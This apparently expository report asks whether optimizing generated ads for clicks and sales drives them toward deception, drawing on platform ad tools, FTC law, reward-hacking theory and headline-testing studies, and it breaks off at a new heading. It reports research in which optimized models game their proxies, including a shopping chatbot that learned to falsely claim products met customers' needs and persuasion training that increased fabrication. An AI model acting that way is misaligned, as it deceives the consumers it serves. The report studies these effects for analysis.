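# Whether Optimizing Generated Ads for Clicks and Sales Produces Deceptive Content

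## How ads are generated and optimized, and what makes one deceptive

Companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon charge other firms to show their ads, usually by the view or by the click. For a long time, advertisers wrote the ads and platforms decided who saw them. In recent years, the platforms have also offered generative models that write headlines, create backgrounds and rearrange the parts of an ad, and they choose among the results by measuring how people respond. The two most important measures are the click-through rate (CTR), which is the number of clicks on an ad divided by the number of times the platform showed it, and conversions, which are the actions the advertiser wants, usually purchases or sign-ups.

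A misleading ad can get many clicks and sales, so a system that writes ads and keeps the ones that perform best might move toward false claims, fake urgency, manipulative page design or pressure on vulnerable people, even if nobody asks it to. In this report, "drift" means a rise in deceptive or exploitative content that optimization causes and nobody requested.

### One ad, from product page to sale

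The Nightjar, a product invented for this example, is a bedside machine that plays sounds to help people fall asleep. It costs $60 and has six sounds built in. A library of several hundred more costs $5 a month. To sell the machine, its maker gives an ad platform a product page, a draft ad, a budget and a goal.

First, a model writes variants of the ad. Google's tool, described in *About text customization in Search campaigns*, draws on the advertiser's web domain, existing ads, search keywords and landing page (the page people reach when they click). It copies some lines from the landing page, and a generative model writes others. In Google's example, a phone seller supplied lines such as "Order online and pick up today", and the tool added lines including "Impressive from every angle" and "Trade-in offers available". The first added line is an opinion, but the second is true only if the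 shop takes trade-ins. Google uses quality models to check that the landing page supports the new lines.

Meta's tool for generating ad text starts from the ad's original text, the firm's earlier ads and its business Page. In Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, the sample draft is "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price". One of the sample variants offers "high-quality options" and another includes the phrase "save big". The draft mentions neither quality nor a big saving. Although this example comes from a manual and not a live ad, it shows how a paraphrase can add a new claim before any customer has clicked. Meta gives no warranty that the generated text is accurate.

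Next the platform decides who sees which version. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on Meta, a system called Andromeda narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands while a page loads, and a model called GEM ranks what remains. An auction decides which ad gets the space, and its ranking rule matters a good deal for dishonest sellers. Two people may never see the same Nightjar ad, because the feature in Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* makes several variations and shows each account the one it is most likely to respond to.

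The platform then records whether people click and buy. The report described in Google's *About the ad-level asset report for responsive search ads* has columns for how often each headline or description appeared and how many conversions followed, neither of which measures whether the text was true. The advertiser defines what counts as a conversion.

Finally, the results change which ads run. Google serves its own generated text only if it predicts that the text will perform better than the advertiser's lines, and it reviews the generated lines at least every 48 hours. The system also automatically removes generated lines with a "low" performance rating, according to Google's answers to advertisers in Search Engine Land's *Google shares automatically-created assets FAQ and marketers give their verdict*. If the Nightjar's maker wrote a careful line, the model wrote a bolder one, and both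 passed the quality checks, Google would choose between them by predicted performance.

### How much of this runs without a person

By late 2026, most ad generation is automated, although a person can usually step in. Generated text is on by default in Performance Max, Google's most automated campaign type (Google, *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*). The equivalent for ordinary search ads is a package called AI Max. Ervin (2026), who manages the product at Google, reported in *We’re upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* that hundreds of thousands of advertisers use it. Ervin also announced that campaigns with the older text generator would move to AI Max automatically from September, with text generation switched on. Campaigns that use the whole package had 7% more conversions or conversion value, at a similar cost, than those that use only its search matching. That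 figure comes from Google's internal data on advertisers outside retail and does not measure whether the text is accurate.

AI Max can choose an ad's destination as well as its words, sending people to whichever page of the advertiser's site Google predicts will perform best. Advertisers can switch these features off, exclude pages and delete lines they dislike. Since October they can also see sample headlines before turning the generator on, as MediaPost's *Google Gives Advertisers 30-Second Automated Ad Previews* (2026) reported. The actual ads can differ from these samples. Because the tool writes new lines for searches nobody anticipated, it will produce text that no one at the advertiser has read.

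Meta's formal rules rely more on human approval. Advertisers who use Meta's programming interface have to opt in to each AI-generated feature, and under the procedure in Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, the ad stays paused until the advertiser previews and activates it. Actual practice seems looser. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports a complaint from the agency Exverus that Meta's AI had altered ads in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. According to the trade magazine Adweek, Meta's new terms make advertisers "solely responsible" for such changes, including those from features Meta turns on itself, though Rijo could not check the quoted wording against Meta's own text.

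Amazon Ads (2026) announced a display format that generates and adjusts ads to suit the placement, device and shopper's intent. The format also links each showing of an ad to later purchases. Amazon can often see the sale directly because it happens in Amazon's own shop.

### Three strengths of optimization

"Optimizing an ad" can mean procedures of very different force, and evidence about one of them does not carry over automatically to the others.

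The mildest form of optimization is choosing among finished drafts. The model writes ten draft ads for the Nightjar, and the platform tests them and keeps the one that sells best. This doesn't change the model. Selection can't add a claim that no draft contained, but it can make a rare claim common. Suppose one draft in fifty calls the Nightjar "clinically proven" when no trial exists and, in the worst case, that claim outsells everything else. A random draft has a 2% chance of containing the claim. The winner among n drafts contains it with probability 1 − 0.98^n, which is 18% for ten drafts and 64% for fifty.

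Training once on past results goes further. Developers take a record of old ads and their click rates and adjust the model to write more like the ads that did well. Meta trained its ad-writing model, AdLlama, this way. Such training can raise the share of drafts that contain the bad claim, and the change affects every advertiser who uses the model. But the record is fixed, so the model learns only from earlier ads and gets no data on how its own new claims perform.

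When each version of a model is trained on people's responses to the previous version's ads, a phrase that appeared by chance in one round can become common a few rounds later. Suppose, for illustration, that each round doubled the odds of a draft containing the claim "clinically proven." If 2% of drafts contained it at first, about 4% would after one round and about 40% after five.

Google documents a selection process for its search ads, in which it generates lines, predicts how they will perform and drops the weakest. Meta is testing a tool that comes closer to a full loop. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how the tool identifies which ads perform well, generates new ones on that basis and tests them, which Meta calls "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next". In June it was open only to selected advertisers, and PPC Land (2026)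 reported that a broader rollout would follow within months. Meta did not specify in its announcement whether the results retrain the model or only go into its instructions for the next ad. Even without retraining, an exaggeration can build up over several rounds if each winning ad serves as the template for the next.

### The legal test

United States law has a fairly settled test for deceptive ads. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in 1983 and restated it in the Federal Register (2016). Under this test, a statement, an omission or a business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers in that situation and is also material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide about the product.

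The word "likely" allows the FTC to act before anyone has been harmed. According to an FTC staff outline of advertising law, hosted by the advertisers' association ANA, the agency need not prove actual injury. The reasonable consumer standard excludes complaints from people who misread a plain statement, but if a practice targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take it. The materiality requirement excludes errors that nobody would act on, such as a wrong founding date for the Nightjar's maker.

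The test does not depend on the advertiser's intent. An ad that a model wrote and an algorithm picked can be as deceptive as a fraudster's, even if no one involved was dishonest. This report therefore does not need to decide whether a language model can intend to mislead. The FTC also requires advertisers to be able to substantiate their claims, so an ad cannot say "clinically proven" without a trial, even if the Nightjar works.

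### Five kinds of content that need separating

Puffery, which is lawful, is vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes for a fact, such as "The coziest nights on Earth." Justia's *False Advertising Under Consumer Protection Laws* recounts the standard American example, Pizza Hut's suit against Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A federal appeals court held that the slogan on its own was puffery. Any ad optimizer will probably produce a lot of puffery, and an audit that counts every boast as deceptive will report a drift toward deception even when the ads have only become more enthusiastic.

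A false claim is an untrue statement that a buyer could rely on. A clear example is "Halves the time it takes to fall asleep" in an ad for a machine that has no such effect.

Omissions are harder to catch than false claims. The Nightjar ad reads, "Hundreds of sleep sounds. $60." Both statements are accurate, so a checker that compares each with the product page will pass them, but the ad leaves out that all but six of the sounds cost $5 a month. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, make a similar point about commercial influence in chatbot answers, where users cannot easily detect or contest what the answer leaves out.

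A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices against their own interests. For example, the Nightjar's ad may be entirely truthful, but the checkout page has the box for a monthly subscription already ticked and the link to cancel in pale grey at the bottom. The FTC's test covers practices as well as statements, so a page layout can be deceptive. Some dark patterns also make false claims, such as a countdown timer that restarts on every visit and so misstates the time left.

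An ad can exploit a vulnerability without saying anything false. Suppose recently bereaved people who are awake at three in the morning buy the Nightjar at twice the usual rate, so the delivery system shows them "Another night like this will make tomorrow worse." The claim may well be true, but it sells because the reader is exhausted and grieving. The ad meets the deception test only if it would mislead a reasonable person in that state. Otherwise, a case would have to rest on the FTC's separate rule against unfair practices, which depends mainly on substantial injury to consumers.

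### Three ways a false claim can get into an ad

If an auditor finds "clinically proven" in a live Nightjar ad, the claim could have got there in several ways. It could be the result of drift, where the system kept lines with those words, or learned to write them, because they sold better. It could also be a fabrication, meaning a factual claim with no basis in the information the language model received, which can appear without any click data. Or a dishonest maker may have put the claim on the product page, and the tool copied it accurately. Google's check might not catch this last case, because it compares the ad with the landing page and leaves the advertiser responsible for whether the page is true.

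The finished ad looks the same in all three cases, so a count of deceptive ads cannot identify the cause. A comparison can. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between what a system produces under an intervention and what it would have produced without one, for the same user and context. The same subtraction works here:

drift = (share of deceptive ads with optimization) − (share without it), for the same model, products and instructions.

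If 6% of the ads a model writes for honest sellers are deceptive before any optimization and 9% are afterwards, the 6% is model error and the increase of three percentage points is drift. Both rates have to be measured on the same products because, if a new ad tool attracts fraudulent sellers, the share of deceptive ads on the platform will rise even though the model writes exactly as it did before.

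In practice, the causes of deception reinforce one another. Selection promotes some drafts that contain fabricated claims, and a dishonest seller can use an honest platform's testing tools to find which of fifty false claims sells best. But optimization doesn't always increase deception. If buyers distrust "clinically proven" and scroll past ads that use it, optimization will remove the claim.

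## Why rewarding clicks and sales can favor false claims

A click on an ad for the Nightjar sleep machine shows that the ad appealed to someone, but not whether it was true, because that person has seen only the ad. If two makers both advertise their machines as "Clinically proven to help you sleep" and only one has a trial to support the claim, readers who can't tell the makers apart will click on both ads equally often. Truth affects the click rate only through what readers already know or suspect. A purchase is slightly better evidence that the ad is true, since the buyer has probably read the product page, but they still haven't tried the machine.

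An honest advertiser also has fewer ads to choose from. The full set of ads includes every true one, so its best ad must score at least as well as the best true ad. This doesn't prove that a false ad will score highest, since the best ad might be true.

### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system does what its objective literally rewards but not what its designers wanted. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Goodhart's law is the more general adage: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

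Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the problem its first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A measure is hackable if some change in behavior would improve the measure but harm the true goal. Suppose a careful Nightjar ad gets two clicks per hundred showings, while an exaggerated one gets three and leaves more buyers disappointed. This one pair of ads is enough to make clicks a hackable measure of what buyers want.

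Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is almost unavoidable for a system that can mix its behaviors in any proportion, as a language model does when it assigns probabilities to texts. Except in trivial cases, a measure is safe only if it ranks every mixture exactly as the true goal does. According to a corrected version of the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), safe and useful measures do exist when the set of options is finite, apart from some degenerate cases. An advertiser choosing among ten finished drafts might therefore have a safe measure available, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is the click rate. These results also concern only what is possible, so they don't show that a particular training run will produce the harmful change.

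In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) experimented with reward models, which are trained to predict how people will rate a text. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on its scores. As they optimized texts to score higher on a smaller model, the large model's scores for those texts rose at first and then fell.

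Later work has shown that this curve is one of several possible shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for a broad class of methods that pick among drafts, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) narrowed the definition of reward hacking to cases where the optimized system does worse on the true goal than the system it started from.

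Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the amount of optimization a reward model can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in its training data, so each tenfold increase in data raises it by the same amount.

In advertising, though, more data addresses only part of the problem. In the experiments by Gao and by Aouad, the true goal was the large model's own preference, and the small models went wrong because they had learned it imperfectly. An ad platform's click predictions can be wrong in a similar way, and records of more ads can improve them. But those records can't narrow the gap between real clicks and truth, so even a perfect click predictor would reward a false claim for every click it attracts.

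Most advertisers want conversions, such as purchases, rather than clicks. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) note that the click rate is usually a proxy for the conversion rate. They trained Meta's AdLlama on clicks because purchases are sparse and make a much noisier signal.

### How training multiplies a small advantage

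AdLlama's training, like much training of this kind, maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model).

Jiang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for length because the model tended to write overly long ads. No term in the objective measures whether the ad is true.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model, which is usually the same model before this training. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the texts that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily the training penalizes this divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty,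 the best strategy is to write only the single text with the highest reward.

With the penalty in place, the optimum has an exact formula. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference model writes text x, and r(x) its reward. The best new model writes x with probability

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof, although its β is the inverse of the one here. For any candidate model π, the objective can be rewritten as

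β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Now compare two texts. Z cancels, and training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(difference in reward / β), a result that *GARDO* (2025) states directly. If every false text earns δ more reward than every true one, the same factor applies to the two groups as a whole:

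odds of a false text after training = odds before × exp(δ/β).

Suppose 2% of the reference model's ads contain a false claim, so the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. If δ/β is 1, training multiplies the odds by 2.72, to 0.055, which is a share of about 5.3%. If δ/β is 3, the factor is 20 and the share is about 29%. The starting share matters too:

| δ/β | False share, starting from 2% | False share, starting from 10% |
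|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 23% |
| 3 | 29% | 69% |

In a system like AdLlama, a small click advantage for false ads can greatly increase their share of the model's output. AdLlama's reward model learned from pairs of ads that differed only in their text, with the higher click rate marking the better one. In the standard version of this method, a text with a reward advantage of δ has odds of exp(δ) of winning such a comparison. If the false version wins 55 pairs in 100, δ is only 0.2. But with β set at 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, δ/β is 2, and the share of false ads grows from 2% to 13%.

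False claims won't all earn the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of the result, in which the average of exp(r/β) within each group determines the direction of the shift. This average gives great weight to rare high rewards. Suppose 95% of false claims put readers off a little and earn 0.5β less than an honest ad, while the other 5% are sensational and earn 4β more. Both the typical and the average false claim earn less than an honest ad, yet training more than triples the odds of a false text. If β were four times as large, making the optimization weaker, the same rewards would slightly lower those odds. A test of an ad system under weak optimization can therefore show false claims becoming less likely even though stronger optimization would make them more likely.

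The KL penalty restrains false claims only because it restrains all change from the original model. It penalizes a new false claim no more than equally unusual harmless text. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, though the reward models they examined did not seem to make such errors.

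Repeated training weakens the penalty further. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, a claim's odds grow by a factor of exp(kδ/β) over k rounds. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes this accumulation and the risk that, without an anchor to the original model, output will concentrate on whatever earns the most reward. A δ/β of only 0.69 is enough to double a claim's odds each round, as happened with "clinically proven" in the earlier illustration.

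### Picking the best draft has the same effect

The earlier calculation for selection without training, which reached 64% with fifty drafts, assumed that "clinically proven" outsells everything else. The effect is still large under a more moderate assumption.

Suppose 5% of drafts are strong sellers, all equally good, and the rest sell less. As before, 2% of all drafts are false, but half of the false ones are strong sellers, so one in five strong sellers is false. The chance that a batch of n drafts contains at least one strong seller is 1 − 0.95^n, and the winner of such a batch is false 20% of the time. Overall, the winner is false in 8.7% of batches of ten and 18.5% of batches of fifty. This share can't exceed 20%, however many drafts the system tries.

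In general, picking the highest-scoring of n drafts amplifies whatever is overrepresented among the top scorers, as Shapira and colleagues also proved. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example in which the scorer gave its highest mark to a bad output that made up only 0.5% of drafts. As the number of drafts increased, the average true quality of the selected draft rose from 0.31 to 0.68 on a scale from zero to one, then fell toward 0.10 as the bad output was selected more often. An advertiser who tested ten drafts at a time might see only the improvement.

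Best-of-n selection also shows that a small KL divergence is enough to make deception common. Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for four drafts. Raising the share of false ads from 2% to 29%, with nothing else changed, requires 0.55, so a KL limit loose enough to allow picking the best of four drafts would also allow that increase.

### Three conditions for drift

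Optimizing ads for clicks or sales makes a model drift toward false claims only if those claims raise the metric, the model can produce them, and the metric doesn't count the harm they cause later.

If readers distrust false claims, δ is negative and the false share shrinks. If honest appeals work as well as false ones, δ is zero. Training then improves honest and dishonest ads equally, so the ads attract more clicks but the false share stays at 2%, however much the system is optimized.

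That result holds for the ideal optimum, but real training learns from limited samples and may settle on the first tactic that works. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,800 mock trials in which one language model, as prosecutor, tried to persuade another, as juror. After adjustment for differences between cases, prompts and models, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a persuaded juror, but logical appeals were also positively associated with persuasion. Training that rewarded only the juror's change of belief still increased fabrication, even though honest persuasion was available. These associations don't prove that each tactic caused the change in belief, and a simulated juror may be easier to fool than a shopper.

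Optimization also can't multiply a claim that never appears. A tool that only rearranges approved sentences will not invent "clinically proven", although it can still drop the sentence about the Nightjar's $5 monthly fee. A tool that writes freely offers less protection because, as Wahi notes, a language model gives some probability to almost any sentence, so in practice the risk depends on how rare a false claim is at the start. If the claim appears in one in a million ads, δ/β would have to be about 10 to bring it to 2%. Reducing fabrication before optimization begins therefore also reduces drift, at least over a few rounds.

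When the metric is measured matters because many costs of a false claim, such as refunds and lost customers, arrive after the sale. If the metric counts them, they lower the reward for false ads and may turn δ negative. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a simulated shop where a chatbot advised customers about products whose features they couldn't see. When simulated customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, it learned to claim that products met their requirements when they didn't. Satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell. When the raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, the chatbot became much more truthful.

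Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Immediate ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the model trained on instant feedback and 3.69 for the other, even though 64% of buyers regretted trusting the first and 23% regretted trusting the second. Still, counting later costs stops drift toward false claims only if those costs outweigh the extra sales and arrive before the platform stops measuring.

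### Why the advantage of false claims has to be measured

The mathematics does not determine the sign or size of δ. A seller free to invent facts can promise whatever readers most want, which suggests a positive value. But readers have seen many such promises and may find a specific true detail more convincing than a grand false promise, which suggests a negative value.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's mistaken belief. On about 30–40% of prompts, publicly available reward models gave a higher average score to answers that endorsed the mistake than to answers that corrected it. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Agreement with the mistake increased on the prompts where it had the higher average score and decreased on the prompts where correction did. Ads could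 easily show the same pattern. For example, calling the Nightjar "clinically proven" might raise sales among exhausted people and lower them among doctors.

Estimating δ requires ads for the same product, shown to similar audiences, that differ only in the false claim. A platform's ordinary records are a poor substitute because sellers who lie may also use better pictures or offer lower prices. Even a well-measured positive δ would not establish drift, since a strong KL penalty can keep the effect small and optimization has little to amplify if the model rarely invents claims. Establishing drift still requires the before-and-after comparison described earlier.

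## Evidence from headline testing and clickbait

News headlines are the best-documented earlier case of publishers testing text on the public and keeping what got clicks. A headline test changes the wording while the article stays the same, which is close to the comparison needed to estimate δ, the click advantage of a false claim. The tests show that headlines get slightly more clicks when they use negative words or hold back information. They don't show how many clicks a false statement gets, because the main dataset doesn't record which headlines were accurate.

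### The Upworthy experiments

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, repackaged videos and stories from elsewhere online for a mass audience. According to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023), editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the most promising were tested. The site's software showed each visitor one of the candidates at random and counted the clicks. Editors watched the results, stopped the test when they were satisfied and usually published the winner.

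In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released Upworthy's records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015. The tests covered 150,817 "packages", each a headline with an image, which the site showed about 538 million times.

Upworthy's editors had no concept of a control group and tested only the packages they expected to do best. The tests therefore mostly compare one catchy headline with another, and could understate how many more clicks a catchy headline gets than a sober summary.

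The randomization also failed for a while. In a correction to the original paper, Matias and colleagues reported that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, between June 2013 and January 2014. The likely cause was a web cache that served only one version at a time, so a headline's click rate depended partly on the hour it ran. The Upworthy Research Archive's website (2024) discourages using data from those months to study cause and effect. The two analyses below used data covering that period. The fault probably adds more noise than bias, since the caching did not depend on a headline's wording.

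### What emotional wording was worth

Robertson and colleagues counted positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, which is 32 extra clicks per 100,000 showings.

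The type of emotion also mattered. Sad words raised clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. Fearful words lowered clicks, contrary to the researchers' prediction, so an optimizer trained on these readers would not simply have learned to frighten people.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair written for the same article and shown with the same image, to find which features were more common in the headline with the higher click rate. A model using simple features of the wording picked the winner 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even among the pairs with the largest gaps in click rate, it was right only 58.3% of the time. Winners more often contained negative words, "I" or "my", and "he" or "she". The word "you", which is common in advertising, made no reliable difference.

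Their estimate for negative words implies that a headline containing one beats an otherwise similar headline about 54.5 times in 100, almost the same as the 55 in 100 used earlier to illustrate how training multiplies a small advantage. With β again at 0.1, training with a reward model that had learned this preference would raise the share of texts with a negative word from 2% to about 11%.

A single Upworthy test could not reliably detect a difference this small. At the site's average click rate, detecting a 2.3% difference would take roughly two million viewers per headline, and the average package had about 3,600. The difference is detectable only when the tests are pooled. A model trained on millions of ads could learn that a certain kind of claim sells slightly better, though an advertiser who tests a few ads might never notice.

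Individual headlines differ far more than these averages suggest. In one pair from Gligorić and colleagues, the winner had a click rate of 12.3% and the loser 5.5%. Some such gaps are due to chance, but the weak predictions also mean that simple word counts explain little of what makes a headline win. These differences matter because a few very successful texts can determine the direction of drift even when the average effect is close to zero, as the mathematics of training showed.

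Some ways of increasing clicks are harmless. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analyzed 7,371 headline tests that the *Washington Post* ran in 2021 and 2022. The *Post*'s testing software showed the better-performing headline to more readers as results came in, much as ad platforms do. Simpler headlines got more clicks at both the *Post* and Upworthy, though the correlations were tiny (0.055 and 0.022). An optimizer that learned to use common words and short sentences would raise clicks without misleading anyone.

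### The curiosity gap

Upworthy's best-known technique was the curiosity gap, in which a headline reveals enough to raise a question but leaves the answer for the article. In an early success, its founders took a video whose caption named only the speaker, Zach Wahls, and his subject, family, and changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got." The video drew 17 million views.

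The idea comes from psychology. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) define curiosity as the desire to fill information gaps, or to answer specific questions that have caught one's attention. The gap has to be the right size, because people may not care about a subject if they know nothing about it and have nothing to find out if they know it all. In the experiments in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, people were more likely to read a chapter after learning that they already knew roughly a third of the answers.

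*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) looked for the same pattern in 8,977 Upworthy tests. It scored each headline from 0 to 5 for concreteness, using word ratings in which "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. Where all the headlines in a test were very vague, the model predicted a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a vaguer one. Where all were very concrete, it predicted 1.06% for a more concrete headline and 1.17% for a vaguer one. About 9% of tests were in the range where being more concrete increased clicks, and 51% were in the range where it reduced them. The paper cautions that Upworthy's visitors may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines.

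These results concern headlines that withhold information, such as "This is What They Got", rather than headlines that state something false, such as one that announces a cure when the article describes a study in mice. Clickbait can include both. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* notes that such headlines often exaggerate an article's main points or make it look more negative than it is. But the concreteness scale and the count of negative words measure only wording, so a true headline and a false one can get the same score. None of these analyses checked the headlines against the articles, so their effect sizes can't be used in place of δ.

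### Studies in which clickbait did not win

Smaller experiments have often found no advantage for curiosity headlines. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine published comparisons of curiosity and summary headlines. Two favored curiosity, three favored the summary and four found no clear difference. They argue that results would disagree in this way if the information gap in a headline works only at the right size. In *The curiosity effect*, Scacco and Muddiman (2019) ran a field test on nine local newspaper websites and found that readers preferred summaries.

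In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (2021), Molina, Sundar and colleagues showed 149 people real headlines, some plain and others in seven clickbait styles, such as lists and questions. The plain headlines got 84 clicks on a "read more" button, while each clickbait style got between 55 and 77. But the headlines were about different subjects, so a plain one about marijuana in hospital delivery rooms was compared with one about why Taylor Swift wears crop tops. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 249 people one of eight headlines for the same story about Iran's nuclear program. The differences in clicks were not statistically significant.

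The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 31 people per headline, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects, so it would have missed an advantage of 2% or even 10%. The plain headline also began with the words "Secret Deal", which are themselves enticing. The two experiments still count against the popular belief that clickbait phrasing strongly attracts readers, but they are compatible with the small effects at Upworthy.

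In a third study, Molina and colleagues ran 371 headlines through four automatic clickbait detectors, and all four agreed on only 47% of them. The result of an audit of generated ads could therefore depend on which classifier it uses. Under three of the four detectors, headlines with lists, "this" or "these", or words like "why" received more shares, comments and reactions on social media than plain ones. These real-world data partly contradict the experiments.

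Readers may also have grown tired of clickbait. In Penn State's *Clickbait headlines might not lure readers much, may confuse AI*, Molina's team suggests that the style had become too common to stand out and that press criticism had made people wary of it. Robertson and colleagues found that click rates at Upworthy fell over time, by much more than any wording they measured changed them, and they also suggest that the novelty wore off. The site's layout and audience changed too, so the decline doesn't prove that readers tired of the style. If they did, a model trained on old click records would keep writing in a style that no longer worked, while one that kept learning from new clicks would switch to another.

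### How platforms changed what they measured

Clicks are a poor measure of what people value. *Urges now, interests later* reports that people tend to choose what they feel an urge to know now and put off what they find interesting, which gives anyone competing for attention a reason to be sensational. The large platforms responded to clickbait by changing what they rewarded.

In 2012 YouTube switched from favoring videos that got clicks to those that people watched for longer. Under that rule, a misleading title helps a video little if viewers leave after ten seconds. But ranking by watch time favors long videos, and a false story scores as well as an equally gripping true one.

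In 2016, Facebook announced that it had adjusted its News Feed to make Upworthy-style headlines less visible, as Matias and colleagues recount. In 2018, according to *Click me…!*, a study of clickbait on social media, it announced that it would prioritize posts likely to attract comments, shares and reactions.

Different emotions seem to drive sharing and clicking. Robertson and colleagues point out that earlier research had linked fear and anger to sharing, although words expressing those emotions did not raise clicks at Upworthy. They suggest that people click in private, to satisfy themselves, and share in public, partly to show others who they are. A metric based on sharing can also reward a headline whose article nobody has read. Molina and colleagues cite an analysis of Twitter in which nobody had clicked on nearly 60% of the links that people shared.

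### Headlines written by language models

Researchers were training models to write catchier headlines well before the current ad tools. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a scorer to recognize sensational headlines, using examples that had attracted many comments, then trained a second model to write headlines that scored highly. Maximizing the score alone produced unnatural phrases, so they also trained the model to imitate ordinary headlines. Human judges then rated 60.8% of its output as sensational. An editor would notice the unnatural phrases at once, but a fluent modern model is more likely to fail in ways that are harder to see.

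*LOLA* (2024) used 17,681 Upworthy tests to study how well language models, either prompted or further trained, can pick the catchiest of several human-written headlines. Because the models only chose among existing headlines, the study can't show what they would write themselves.

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as legitimate techniques used to excess. As a language model rewrites a headline, one guide model steers it toward engaging features and another steers it away from clickbait. An editor can adjust the weight of each guide to get anything from a neutral paraphrase to a livelier version. The system was trained on synthetic examples of clickbait, and its clickbait guide penalizes excessive style, so a calmly worded false statement might pass.

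Few if any studies, even in 2025 and 2026, appear to have trained a language model to write headlines using real readers' clicks and then checked its headlines for accuracy. The closest experiments use social media posts written for simulated audiences.

### What carries over to ads

Preferences too small to detect in a single test become visible across thousands of tests, and an optimizer can act on them. Of the lessons from headline testing, this one applies best to generated ads. The particular preferences of Upworthy's visitors may not apply, since those visitors were choosing free stories about everyday life and entertainment more than ten years ago.

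Another difference is that a publisher earns money from each visit, even if the reader is disappointed, while an advertiser who pays per click loses money on each visitor who doesn't buy. If the Nightjar's maker ran "She put this by her bed and couldn't believe what happened", it would pay for many visits from people who had no interest in a sleep machine. Optimizing for purchases would probably remove that ad.

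Someone who clicks on a false headline can discover the mismatch within seconds by reading the article, but someone who buys the Nightjar because an ad calls it "clinically proven to help you sleep" may need weeks to find out that the machine doesn't work. The buyer has also lost $60 instead of a few seconds, and is much more likely to complain or demand a refund. Complaints and refunds restrain an optimizer only if its metric counts them.

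Withholding information also has a different effect when there is something to buy. A curiosity headline withholds information that the reader gets by clicking. But if an ad leaves out the Nightjar's monthly fee, and the product page and checkout omit it too, the buyer learns of the fee only after paying.

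## False scarcity, countdown timers and fake urgency in online shops

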